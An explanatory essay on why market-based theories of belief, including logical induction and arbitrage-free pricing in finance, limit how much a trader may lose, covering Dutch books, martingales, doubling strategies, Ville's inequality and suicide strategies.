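# Why market-based models of reasoning limit how much a trader can lose

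## Beliefs as prices, and traders who test them

In a market-based model of reasoning, a reasoner's probabilities are prices at which it must buy and sell bets with anyone who asks. Its beliefs count as good if nobody can make unlimited money by betting against them. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose versions appeared in 1931 and 1937. In mathematical finance, the study of which asset prices leave no room for free profit is closely related. Since 2016, the theory of logical induction has applied the idea to reasoners who are unsure about mathematics. When betting can continue forever, these theories also limit how much a bettor may lose. That limit affects which of the reasoner's mistakes the betting is certain to correct.

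### Shares, prices and short sales

The basic contract is a share that pays $1 if a given sentence is true and nothing if it is false. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses shares in mathematical sentences, but the sentence could also be about tomorrow's weather.

The price of a share can serve as a probability. Suppose someone believes to degree x that it will rain tomorrow, and a share in rain pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. For that person, the share's expected payoff, or probability-weighted average, is x · $1 + (1 − x) · $0 = $x, so $x is the most they should pay. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reverses this reasoning to measure belief. If 70 cents is the most a person will pay for the share, that person believes in rain to degree 0.7. They prefer to buy below that price, prefer to sell above it, and are indifferent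 at it.

Anyone who disagrees with a price has a reason to trade. If a share that pays $1 if it rains costs 70 cents, and a trader puts the chance of rain at 80%, it expects to make 10 cents per share. In these theories, a trader is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell based on the day and the price history. A person or a program could follow the rule.

A trader who thinks a price is too high can sell shares it does not own, which is called going short. The seller receives the price immediately and owes the buyer $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues record such a sale as the purchase of a negative number of shares. Selling a share in A for 70 cents has the same effect as buying a share in not-A for 30 cents, because in both cases the trader loses 30 cents if A is true and gains 70 cents if A is false. The most a buyer can lose on one share is its price, and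 the most a seller can lose is $1 minus the price, so a trader can lose a large amount only by trading many shares.

An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how the accounts work. A trader knows some arithmetic and has doubts about Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at the market price of 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells one share of the conjecture at 98 cents.

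| Trade | Cash on the day | Final gain if Goldbach is true | Final gain if Goldbach is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90¢ | −$3.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Sell 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5¢ | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |
| Sell 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98¢ | +$0.98 | −$0.02 | +$0.98 |
| All three together | −$2.47 | +$0.53 | +$1.53 |

The trader pays out $2.47 and makes a profit whether the conjecture is true or false. The two right-hand columns show its net worth in a given possible world, which is its cash plus the value of its holdings in that world. A trader's net worth usually differs between worlds, so a limit on losses has to specify which worlds it applies to.

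### The Dutch book argument

A reasoner's prices for a sentence A and for not-A must add up to $1, or a trader can profit without knowing anything about A. Suppose the reasoner prices both at 60 cents. A trader sells the reasoner one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader pays back $1 and the reasoner loses 20 cents. If both prices were 40 cents, the trader would buy both shares for 80 cents and collect $1.

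Gamblers call a set of bets a book, and a book that guarantees a loss to one side is a Dutch book. The same trick works against other violations of the laws of probability. If A and B cannot both be true, the price of "A or B" should be the sum of their separate prices. A reasoner that prices A at 40 cents, B at 20 cents and "A or B" at 50 cents will buy a share in A and a share in B for 60 cents in total, and sell a share in "A or B" for 50 cents. The two shares it bought always pay exactly what it owes on the share it sold, so it loses 10 cents whatever happens.

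The general result, called the Dutch book theorem, is that a reasoner whose prices break the laws of probability will lose money for certain on some set of bets at those prices. Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. De Finetti called prices "coherent" if nobody can exploit them in this way.

The theorem matters largely because prices that obey the laws of probability are not exposed to a guaranteed loss. If the prices are the reasoner's own probabilities, each bet at those prices has an expected payoff of zero under those probabilities. Any finite collection of such bets also has an expected payoff of zero, because expectations add. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected payoff, so no such collection exists.

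Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this converse in 1955 for a finite number of bets. That restriction matters later because finitely many bets at fixed stakes always have a worst case, which anyone can find by filling in a table like the one above. The possible loss is therefore already limited, without a separate rule to cap it.

Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem proves about rationality. A person with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet. The same incoherent prices would also guarantee the person a gain if the opponent took the other side of each bet, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that people do not value each extra dollar equally, and that a bet can change the belief it is supposed to measure. Someone may be nearly certain of the sentence "I will buy no bets today," but would be unwise to pay 99 cents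 for a share in it, since the purchase makes it false. For reasons like these, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects the idea that a degree of belief is simply a readiness to bet.

The objections have less force against a market-based model, which doesn't need that idea. Its rules require the reasoner to trade, let the opponent choose the side, and count only money. Under those rules, a sure loss does show that the prices are faulty. Whether the rules capture what anyone means by good reasoning is a separate question, and the best evidence is which kinds of beliefs survive the betting.

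### Arbitrage and martingales

Mathematical finance calls the trader's side of a Dutch book arbitrage. Schachermayer's *The Notion of Arbitrage and Free Lunch in Mathematical Finance* defines it informally as a profit made with no risk and no net investment. In the paper's example, a dollar costs 1 euro in New York and 0.999 euros in Paris. A trader can buy dollars in Paris, sell the same number in New York at the same moment and keep the difference. Because the trade has no risk, the trader should make it on as large a scale as possible, and the buying and selling soon push the two prices together. The trader who sold A and not-A at 60 cents each was also engaged in arbitrage. It took in $1.20 before paying out anything, and it could have sold a thousand pairs without taking on any risk.

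Prices that offer no such opportunities are closely related to martingales. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's capital in a fair game. Suppose a share pays $1 if two fair coins both land heads. Before the first toss, it is worth 25 cents. After the toss, it is worth either 50 cents or nothing, with equal probability, which averages to 25 cents. The price will certainly move, but nobody can expect it to rise or fall on average.

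Whether a price is a martingale depends on the probabilities one assumes. Schachermayer considers a stock that costs 1 euro today and will cost either 2 euros or half a euro tomorrow. If the two outcomes are equally likely, tomorrow's average price is 1.25 euros and the stock is not a martingale. If the good outcome has probability 1/3 and the bad one 2/3, the average is exactly 1 euro and the stock is a martingale. Harrison and Pliska proved the fundamental theorem of asset pricing in 1981 for markets with finitely many possible outcomes. They showed that such a market is free of arbitrage exactly when its prices are a martingale under some assignment of probabilities that treats the same outcomes as impossible as the original one does. This is nearly the same as the Dutch book theorem and its converse, because in both cases the safe prices are averages under some set of probabilities.

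A trader seems to have no way to beat such prices. Over any fixed number of bets on fair coin tosses at the right odds, its expected profit is zero, no matter how it chooses when and how much to bet.

### Why a reasoner with limited time cannot be coherent

Coherent probabilities must add up correctly, but the laws of probability also require every logical truth to have a probability of 1, including those nobody has worked out yet. Garrabrant and colleagues use the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the difficulty. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A perfectly coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

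A reasoner who has not done the calculation might sensibly price the claim that the digit is a 7 at 10 cents, because there are ten possible digits. But a trader who has done the calculation can take money from this reasoner without any risk, by buying at 10 cents if the digit is a 7 and selling at 10 cents if it is not. The philosopher Ellery Eells made the general point in 1990 that a bookie can run a Dutch book, in de Finetti's sense, by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. A reasoner would therefore have to be logically omniscient to be safe from Dutch books.

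More computing time helps only up to a point, because no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. Requiring people to avoid Dutch books is also somewhat perverse, because it makes no allowance for ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has no idea that a particular sentence is a logical truth. A confidence of one half seems more reasonable for that person than complete certainty, but only complete certainty avoids a Dutch book.

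### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by considering only traders with limited computing power. They weaken it further by judging the reasoner on its whole record, so a mistake does no lasting harm if the reasoner eventually stops making it.

Each day, the reasoner publishes prices for mathematical sentences. A deductive process runs alongside it, slowly announcing sentences that have been proved. This process is like a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In the standard example, by day n the process has announced every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to get ahead of this process by giving high prices to sentences that will later be proved and low prices to those that will be refuted.

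The traders see the prices and try to profit from them. Each trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that the time it spends on its decision for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the condition on the reasoner, which is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. A sequence of prices that meets this condition is a logical inductor.

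Such prices exist, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that computes them for any deductive process. Their paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner uncertain about logic. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow. For example, the prices converge and are coherent in the limit. If a fast program can generate an endless list of theorems, the reasoner learns to price each new one close to $1 on the day it appears in the list, possibly long before anyone can prove it. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) interpret the main result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the economists' claim that market prices already reflect the available information. The guarantees concern the long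 run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical.

Suppose a reasoner violates the condition by keeping the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, even after the deductive process announces the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share every day. By the end of day 9 it has spent $4.50 on nine shares, and nobody has yet proved that they are worth anything. From day 10 on, every share it holds is worth $1, so each new purchase brings a profit of 50 cents. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead and its profit keeps growing without limit, although it never had more than $4.50 at risk.

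For nine days this trader could have lost money, whereas the seller of A and not-A and the currency trader in Paris and New York could not lose at all. Garrabrant and colleagues have to permit some risk, because a trader who bets on a sentence before anyone has proved it always risks the sentence being false. But they require that the trader's net worth never fall below some fixed number. Finance theorists do much the same. In the formal version of Schachermayer's definition, a trading strategy counts only if its accumulated losses always stay below some constant, a "credit line". When introducing the requirement, Schachermayer says only that it is there "for technical reasons".

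The reasoner must set prices that no trader can exploit for unlimited gain while risking only a limited loss. Ruling out unlimited gain is easy to justify, since a reasoner that pays out money forever is plainly getting something wrong. It is harder to see why a trader's debts along the way should matter if the trader can make unlimited money. If the limit on losses is necessary, we also need to know which mistakes in the prices will survive because no trader can afford to bet against them.

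## How doubling the stakes beats a fair price

Correct prices are safe over a fixed number of bets. But a trader that can keep betting for as long as it likes, and borrow as much money as it needs, will make money even at correct prices if it doubles its stake after every loss until it wins.

### A dollar from a fair coin

Suppose a reasoner sells shares in "the next toss will be heads" at 50 cents. The coin is fair, so the price is correct. A trader buys two shares for $1. If the coin lands heads, the shares pay $2, and the trader stops with a profit of $1. If it lands tails, the trader loses $1 and stakes $2 on the next toss. The trader keeps doubling the stake after each loss until the coin lands heads.

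| Toss | Stake | Total loss if every toss so far is tails | Profit if this is the first heads | Chance of no heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | $1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | $4 | $7 | $1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | $8 | $15 | $1 | 1/16 |
| 10 | $512 | $1,023 | $1 | 1/1,024 |
| 20 | $524,288 | $1,048,575 | $1 | 1/1,048,576 |

After k tails in a row, the trader has lost 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 dollars. Its next stake is 2^k dollars, so heads on the next toss leaves it exactly $1 ahead. The chance of k tails in a row is 1/2^k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows. An endless run of tails therefore has probability zero, so the trader ends up $1 ahead with probability one.

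The trader can then start again with a stake of $1. Each heads completes a round and earns $1, so just after any heads the trader's total profit equals the number of heads so far. That number grows forever, so the profit has no upper limit. The trader's debts have no limit either, because with probability one a run of tails will eventually take its net worth below any given floor.

The strategy also works when the price isn't 50 cents. Suppose the reasoner charges 90 cents for the same share, which is far too much. The trader buys ten shares for $9 and gains $1 if the coin lands heads. After tails it buys 100 shares for $90, then 1,000 shares for $900, and the first heads again leaves it $1 ahead. Chapman (2010), in *Risk, Return and Credit*, similarly concludes that gamblers with enough credit can make an eventual win as likely as they please even when every bet is unfavorable, although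 their expected profit is negative. In the 90-cent example, a trader who gives up after three tosses gains $1 with probability 7/8 and loses $999 with probability 1/8, for an expected loss of $124.

The trader needs unlimited credit and enough time for any number of bets. Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That's Guaranteed to Make Money* points out that even a gambler with unlimited money could die before the winning toss. But infinitely many bets fit into an hour if the trader places the first after half the hour, the second after three quarters, the third after seven eighths, and so on. By the end of the hour, the trader has won its dollar with probability one. No casino could run such a game, but many models in mathematical finance let traders buy and sell at every instant, so the problem arises there.

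### The same strategy with $1,023

Now suppose the trader has $1,023 and no credit. This pays for exactly ten bets, from $1 up to $512. The trader gains $1 if at least one of the ten tosses is heads, which has probability 1,023/1,024. Otherwise it loses everything. Its expected gain is

(1,023/1,024) × $1 − (1/1,024) × $1,023 = 0.

A bigger bankroll doesn't raise the trader's expected profit. An eleventh bet would require another $1,024, and it would halve the chance of ruin but slightly more than double the loss. With money for N bets, the trader loses 2^N − 1 dollars with probability 1/2^N, so the expected loss from ruin is just under $1 for any large N and exactly cancels the expected gain from the probable win.

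*Notes on Doubling Strategies* (McDonald, 2006) compares this with betting that has no limit on the number of bets. The trader then never reaches a last bet at which it has to accept its losses. The only result with positive probability is a gain of $1, so the expected gain rises from zero to $1.

Someone who tries the strategy a few times can easily miss the danger. In *The martingale index*, a paper on self-deception in betting and finance, Dimitrov and Shafer (2025) calculate the gambler's average return as a percentage of the money put up. For a gambler who can afford ten or more bets on a fair coin, it is about 61%, although the average gain in dollars is zero. Half of all attempts turn $1 into $2, a return of 100%, and another quarter earn $1 on an outlay of $3. The rare attempt that loses $1,023 counts as a return of −100%, the same as losing a single dollar. According to Dimitrov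 and Shafer, Nick Leeson, the trader who brought down Barings Bank in 1995, habitually got out of trouble by repeatedly doubling his bet, and later turned to fraud.

### The optional stopping theorem

The doubling trader doesn't predict how the coin will land. It chooses only how much to stake and when to stop. The optional stopping theorem gives conditions under which these choices can't raise its expected winnings. The theorem applies to any stopping rule that uses only what has happened so far, which excludes rules such as "stop just before the next loss".

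In McDonald's version, the expected profit from repeating a fair game is zero if two conditions hold:

1. The player is certain not to play forever.
2. The expected value of the largest amount the player has at risk is finite.

Doubling satisfies the first condition with probability one, and lasts only two tosses on average, but it breaks the second condition. The trader stops at toss n with probability 1/2^n, and its largest stake by then is 2^(n−1) dollars. Toss 1 therefore contributes (1/2) × $1 = 50 cents to the expected largest stake, toss 2 contributes (1/4) × $2 = 50 cents, and every later toss contributes another 50 cents, so the expected largest stake is infinite.

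Other versions of the theorem use conditions that are easier to check. The expected profit is zero if the player makes at most some fixed number of bets, as the trader with $1,023 does. It is also zero if no single stake exceeds a fixed amount and the average number of bets before stopping is finite. Doubling with unlimited credit meets neither condition, because no fixed number of bets is certain to include a win and the stakes have no ceiling.

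### Ville's inequality

A limit on losses gives a different kind of guarantee, which holds however long the betting lasts. Suppose a trader starts with $1, bets only in a fair game and never lets its capital fall below zero. The probability that its capital ever reaches $c is then at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. For example, no such strategy has more than a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100.

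Suppose the trader stops as soon as its capital reaches $c, or after N bets if that comes first. The game is fair and has a fixed maximum number of bets, so the trader's expected final capital is exactly the $1 it started with. Let P be the probability that it reaches $c within the N bets. If it does, it finishes with at least $c. Otherwise it finishes with at least zero, because it is never in debt. Its expected final capital is therefore at least P × c, so P × c ≤ 1 and P ≤ 1/c. This holds for every N, so the chance of ever reaching $c is also at most 1/c.

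The proof uses the loss limit to ensure that the unsuccessful cases are worth at least zero. If the trader could go into debt, those cases could have a large negative value. They could then offset a large gain that has a probability close to one, which is how doubling works.

The inequality is named after the French mathematician Jean Ville. Ville (2005), in *A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives*, a translation of work from the 1930s, describes a player who starts with one unit of capital and risks some proportion of the current capital on each round. The player can't go into debt, because they never bet more than they have. Ville announced in 1936 that if the player bets on a fair coin, the capital stays below some finite limit with probability one. This follows from the inequality, because to grow without limit the capital would have to pass 100 units, 1,000 units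 and every other amount, and the probability of that is smaller than 1/c for every amount c, so it is zero.

The same holds for a trader who starts with nothing but may lose up to L dollars, because it is effectively starting with L dollars. To make a profit of G dollars, it has to turn L into L + G, so its chance of ever doing so is at most L/(L + G). With $1,023 to lose, its chance of winning $1 is at most 1,023/1,024, which is exactly what doubling the stakes achieves. Its chance of winning $1,023 is at most one half, which it could reach by staking everything on one toss. If it instead tried to win that amount by doubling the stakes, at $1 a round, it would have to win 1,023 rounds in a row, and its chance of doing so is only about 37%.

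The size of the loss limit makes no difference in the long run. A trader that can lose at most $1 million has at most one chance in 1,001 of ever making $1 billion, and its chance of making unlimited money is still zero. But the trader can't raise the limit whenever its losses reach it, since that would give it unlimited credit.

### Why correct beliefs have to pass the test

The case for limiting losses combines these results with a requirement on any test of beliefs.

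1. A test of beliefs should not fail beliefs that are correct.
2. If traders can run up unlimited debts, a doubling trader makes unlimited money even from correct prices.
3. A test that fails a reasoner whenever some trader makes unlimited money must therefore restrict what traders can do.
4. With a fixed limit on losses, no trader can make unlimited money from correct prices, except with probability zero.

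The first premise is hard to reject when the reasoner is pricing a fair coin. A reasoner who loses money at 50 cents can't do better by changing the price, because doubling the stakes works just as well at 49 or 51 cents. If the trader has unlimited credit, every price fails the test, so failing it isn't evidence that the reasoner has made a mistake.

The correct belief is less obvious in mathematics than it is for a coin, but a doubling trader can still beat the sensible price of 10 cents for the claim that an uncalculated digit of π is a 7. Without calculating anything, it bets on a 7 at each new digit, raises its stake after every miss, and makes money as long as 7s keep turning up. A trader who has worked out the digits also takes the reasoner's money, but by knowing something the reasoner doesn't. To detect errors, the test has to distinguish these two traders. The amount each has to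 risk is a good way to do so, because the trader who knows the digits never has to lose anything.

Doubling the stakes has an expected profit of zero over any finite number of bets, so the test could disqualify it by counting expected profits rather than money. But calculating an expected profit requires the correct probabilities, and if those were available, nobody would need traders to test the reasoner's beliefs. A trader's losses can be read from its accounts without knowing those probabilities.

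A trader whose losses are limited can still make a large profit from many of the reasoner's incorrect beliefs. Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of heads at 50 cents while the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trader starts with $1 and always stakes a fifth of its capital on heads, so each heads multiplies its capital by 1.2 and each tails by 0.8. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, it has more than $500 million. It never borrowed, so it could not have lost more than its original dollar.

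### Limiting the stakes or the number of bets

Traders need some restriction, and a loss limit is enough, but other restrictions would also stop the doubling strategy. The most familiar is a limit on the size of each bet. Dimitrov and Shafer report that casinos typically allowed bets of no more than 100 times the minimum in the early 19th century and 1,000 times in the late 20th. With a $1 minimum and a $100 limit, a gambler can double from $1 to $64 but can't place the eighth bet, of $128. A $1,000 limit stops the strategy after ten straight losses, which total $1,023.

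A trader with unlimited credit can beat a fair coin even without raising its stake. It bets $1 on heads every time and stops when it is $1 ahead. Its chance of succeeding is about 89% within 50 tosses and about 99% within 10,000, and it approaches one as the number of tosses grows. If the trader doesn't stop, its profit will eventually pass $2, $100 and every other amount, with probability one. It may owe a great deal in the meantime, and the average number of tosses needed to get $1 ahead is infinite, which is why the optional stopping theorem doesn't apply. So if only stakes were capped, a reasoner whose prices are correct would still count as exploitable.

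A cap on stakes would also exclude traders who do no harm. The trader who turned $1 into $500 million by betting a fifth of its capital had to make very large bets toward the end. It risked only its own capital, nearly all of it earlier winnings, and its success was good evidence that the price was wrong.

Limiting the number of bets has the opposite defect, because it protects incorrect prices along with correct ones. If each trader can make at most 1,000 bets of finite size, nobody can make unlimited money, however wrong the prices are. The trader who bought a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day would have to stop after 1,000 days with a profit of at most $500, and the reasoner could keep the absurd price forever. A theory that judges a reasoner on its endless record must therefore let traders keep betting for as long as a mistake lasts.

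The cap would not stop traders from relying on debt, either. A trader whose lender is willing to cover a possible loss of $1,048,575 can win $1 within twenty bets with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Over a short period, this would look almost exactly like risk-free profit.

### From casinos to finance theory

Gamblers called the doubling strategy a martingale long before mathematicians analyzed it. *The Origins of the Word "Martingale"* (Mansuy, 2009) traces the gambling sense to a French dictionary of 1750, in which the abbé Prévost described players of the card game faro who double the stake after every loss, so that a single win lets them leave with a profit. Casanova claimed to have won with it three or four times a day in Venice for the rest of a carnival season, but admitted that losing a sixth card in a row would have used up all the money.

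Dimitrov and Shafer write that casinos in the 19th century encouraged such systems because players who believed in them kept betting. Ville met at least one gambler who claimed to have a winning system for roulette, and he borrowed the gamblers' word "martingale" in his 1939 doctoral thesis. The American mathematician Joseph Doob reviewed the thesis and adopted the term. This is how a word for a way of beating fair odds came to mean the capital of a player in a fair game.

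*Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets* (Harrison and Kreps, 1979) made martingales central to finance. *Martingales, Arbitrage, and Portfolio Choice* (Duffie, 1994) credits Harrison and Kreps with introducing, in more or less its definitive form, the idea of finding probabilities under which all prices are martingales. The connection between such probabilities and the absence of arbitrage fails if traders can double their stakes faster and faster. *Multiperiod Securities and the Efficient Allocation of Risk* (Kreps, 1982), which refers to the 1979 paper for the basic idea, explains that some strategies then turn nothing into something even in the standard model of stock prices, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes used to price options. The same happens in almost every model with continuous trading, no trading costs and at least two assets.

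One way to rule out doubling was to limit the number of trades. Harrison and Kreps let traders change their holdings only finitely many times, on dates fixed in advance. This excludes doubling within a finite period, but it also excludes the strategy used to price options. An option gives its owner the right to trade a stock at a set price. Black, Scholes and Robert Merton priced options by showing that a trader could reproduce an option's payoff exactly by continuously adjusting a holding of the stock. Schachermayer's *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* points out that strategies limited to finitely many trades can't do this.

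Kreps called the restriction unnatural but also gave an argument for it. A market with continuous trading is an idealized version of one with many trading dates, so traders in the idealized market should perhaps not be able to do things that traders in the real one can't approximate. This defense is reasonable for a market that closes on a known date, but it doesn't apply to a reasoner who publishes new prices every day without end.

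As a more natural alternative, Kreps suggested a credit limit, under which the value of a trader's holdings could never fall below some fixed negative amount, −L. Kreps knew of no such theory in 1982, but finance theorists later built one. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* states that its credit limit is there to rule out doubling strategies.

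## Suicide strategies, and the different ways to limit losses

Even with a credit limit that rules out a guaranteed profit from betting on a fair coin, a trader can still bet in a way that is certain to lose a dollar. Harrison and Pliska (1981), in *Martingales and stochastic integrals in the theory of continuous trading*, used the term "suicide strategy" for a plan that starts with money and loses all of it with probability one.

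### The doubling strategy in reverse

A trader following a suicide strategy takes the other side of every bet that the doubling trader makes. The doubling trader stakes $1, $2, $4 and so on, on heads. The suicide trader starts with $1 and stakes the same amounts on tails, doubling its money with each tails and losing everything on the first heads. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* compares this to a roulette player who leaves the bet and all the winnings on the table until the first loss.

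| Tosses so far | Doubling trader's gain | Suicide trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 |
| Tails | −$1 | $2 |
| Tails, tails | −$3 | $4 |
| Tails, tails, tails | −$7 | $8 |
| Tails, tails, tails, heads | $1 | $0 |

In every row, the suicide trader's net worth is $1 minus the doubling trader's gain. That gain starts at zero, never exceeds $1 and ends at $1, so the suicide trader's net worth starts at $1, never falls below zero and ends at zero.

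Over a fixed number of tosses, the suicide strategy is a fair gamble. After ten tosses, the trader has $1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and nothing otherwise, so its expected net worth is still $1. The loss is certain only if the tosses never end, and the same is true of the doubling trader's gain.

A loss limit rules out the doubling strategy but allows its reverse, the suicide strategy, because a suicide trader never loses more than its $1. In a Dutch book argument with finitely many bets, the opponent can take either side of any set of bets. But when betting is endless and losses are limited, a strategy may be allowed even though its reverse is not.

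The reasoner takes the other side of the suicide trader's bets, so it gains the dollar the trader loses. This can still harm the reasoner, because in logical induction the losses of some traders can pay for the endless gains of others.

### Two costs for the same payoff

In finance, suicide strategies make it unclear what a payoff costs. The stock from the earlier example costs 1 euro today and will cost either 2 euros or half a euro tomorrow. Suppose a trader wants to end up with 1 euro if the stock rises and nothing if it falls. The trader starts with a third of a euro, borrows another third and buys two-thirds of a share. If the stock rises, the holding is worth 4/3 euros, and 1 euro is left after the loan is repaid. If the stock falls, the holding is worth a third of a euro, just enough to repay the loan. The payoff therefore costs a third of a euro, which is also its expected value under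 the probabilities that make the stock a martingale.

Another trader could start with 4/3 euros, follow the same plan with a third of a euro, and lose the remaining euro through a suicide strategy before tomorrow. This trader would get the same payoff at four times the cost. Anyone can add a suicide strategy of any size to any plan, so there is no limit to how much a payoff can cost.

This conflicts with the law of one price, one of the economic criteria in *The Harrison-Pliska Story* (Pliska, 2010). Under this law, two portfolios certain to have the same final value must have the same value at every earlier date. Arbitrage would normally enforce the law, but here it would require selling the 4/3-euro plan, which means taking the other side of a suicide strategy. That amounts to doubling, which the loss limit forbids.

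Theorists therefore define the price of a payoff as the least money a trader needs to end up with at least that payoff, using an admissible strategy. Delbaen and Schachermayer (1997), in *Non-Arbitrage and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, consider this price for payoffs that are never negative, in markets with bounded prices. If any finite amount is enough, there is a smallest such amount. It equals the highest expected payoff under any probabilities that make the prices martingales, in a slightly weakened sense.

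The word "highest" matters when several sets of probabilities qualify. If the stock in the example could also stay at 1 euro, its chance of rising could be anything up to a third, and the highest expected payoff would still be a third of a euro. The original plan would still work, with a third of a euro left over if the price didn't move.

*The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* calls the outcome of an admissible strategy maximal if no other admissible strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The outcome of a suicide strategy isn't maximal, because doing nothing is better.

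### Good traders who go broke

Some strategies that lose everything against correct prices are still useful. The trader who staked a fifth of its capital on every toss turned $1 into more than $500 million when the coin landed heads 60% of the time. If the coin is fair, each pair of one heads and one tails multiplies its capital by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, its $1 shrinks to about a billionth of a dollar. Its capital approaches zero with probability one, so its strategy is a suicide strategy against the correct price.

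Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) study statistical tests that work by betting in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on a series of independent observations between 0 and 1. The odds are fair if the observations have the assumed mean, and the bettor can never go into debt. The standard strategies make unlimited money with probability one if the assumed mean is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that these strategies also lose everything with probability one if the assumed mean is right, unless the observations never vary.

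Their criterion uses the fraction of capital that a bettor stakes each time. Leaving aside bettors who stake everything and lose, a bettor goes broke exactly when the squares of these fractions add up to infinity. A bettor who always stakes a fifth goes broke, because 1/25 + 1/25 + … grows without limit. A bettor who halves the fraction every time keeps some of its money, but it soon bets almost nothing, so it can't make unlimited money from a mistake that lasts forever.

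A bettor can also protect itself by keeping some cash out of the betting. If it sets aside 20 cents of its first dollar and bets the rest in one of the standard ways, it loses the other 80 cents when the assumed mean is right. When the mean is wrong, betting the whole dollar the same way would eventually leave it with 25% more than it has after holding back the 20 cents. A ban on strategies that are certain to lose against correct prices would therefore exclude some of the traders who are best at finding incorrect prices.

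### Floors under net worth

The simplest loss limit is a rule that a trader's net worth can never fall below zero, so a trader with nothing can't risk anything. In *Nonnegative Wealth, Absence of Arbitrage, and Feasible Consumption Plans* (1988), Dybvig and Huang showed that this rule excludes all arbitrage if some set of probabilities makes the prices fair for traders who trade only finitely many times. They also showed that traders can still make the choice they would have made under the usual alternative, a condition on the average size of a trader's positions.

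Under the usual definition, a strategy is admissible if the trader's net worth never falls below −M for some constant M. Different strategies can have different values of M, but each strategy's M must be the same on every day and in every possible outcome.

A lower limit on a trader's wealth is too weak if it applies only on the last day. Pliska lists such a limit among the possible restrictions on trading, but a trader who doubles the bet after each loss and fits infinitely many bets into an hour can satisfy it, however much the trader owes along the way.

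If a strategy respects some loss limit, any limit on the trader's losses on the last day also holds on every earlier day, provided that the market has no arbitrage and trading is free. *Admissible Trading Strategies under Transaction Costs* (Schachermayer, 2018) describes this result as well known. Suppose a trader is $5 in debt at noon but certain to break even by evening. Somebody else could copy the trader's trades from noon onward, without the debt, and be certain to make at least $5, which would be arbitrage.

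Schachermayer also shows that trading costs can break this connection. Suppose traders can sell a share for only 90% of what it costs to buy. A trader borrows 10 euros and buys ten shares at 1 euro each. The purchase price dips to 90 cents and then recovers to 1 euro. After the recovery, the trader can sell the shares for 9 euros, a loss of 1 euro. At the low point, the trader could have sold them for only 8.10 euros, a loss of 1.90 euros. A loss limit of 1.50 euros would have stopped a trader who would otherwise have ended up losing only 1 euro.

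A strict floor also rules out debts that are extremely unlikely. Zame (2022), in *Asset Trading in Continuous Time*, gives the example of a consumer whose future income is always more than 1 unit and sometimes more than 3. They want to exchange it for a steady income of less than 2, so they must give up more than 1 unit whenever the income exceeds 3. A consumer who trades continuously can arrange this. A consumer who trades on separate dates has to make a last trade, after which the income could still fall almost to 1. They can't promise to pay more than 1 unit in any outcome, because they might be unable to pay.

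This is awkward for Kreps's argument that traders in an idealized market shouldn't be able to do things that real traders can't approximate. By that standard, continuous trading lets traders do too much even when they all obey the floor. Zame considers allowing traders to default instead, but then the results depend on how the model treats defaulters, and traders would often choose plans that risk default.

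### Rules about positions and borrowing

Other rules restrict what a trader holds or borrows. Pliska's list includes a ban on borrowing, but this isn't enough by itself if traders can sell short. A doubling trader can raise $1 by selling two shares, at 50 cents each, that pay $1 apiece if the coin lands tails. If it does, the trader owes $2, so it sells four shares in the next toss for $2 and uses the money to pay the first buyers. After another tails it sells eight. It never borrows cash and has $1 left after every round of payments, but the number of shares it sells keeps doubling until the coin lands heads.

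A constant limit can also exclude trades that have nothing to do with doubling. A trader who sells a stock short loses money when its price rises, and that price has no ceiling. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* describes a looser rule, due to the mathematician Jia-An Yan, that lets a trader lose up to M × (1 + the current stock price). If a trader sells one share short at $100 and the price reaches $1,000, the trader has lost $900, and with M = 1 the rule allows a loss of $1,001. Someone who also owned $M in cash and M shares of the stock could always cover any loss within this limit. For a share that never costs more than $1, the limit is between M and 2M dollars, so a constant limit works nearly as well.

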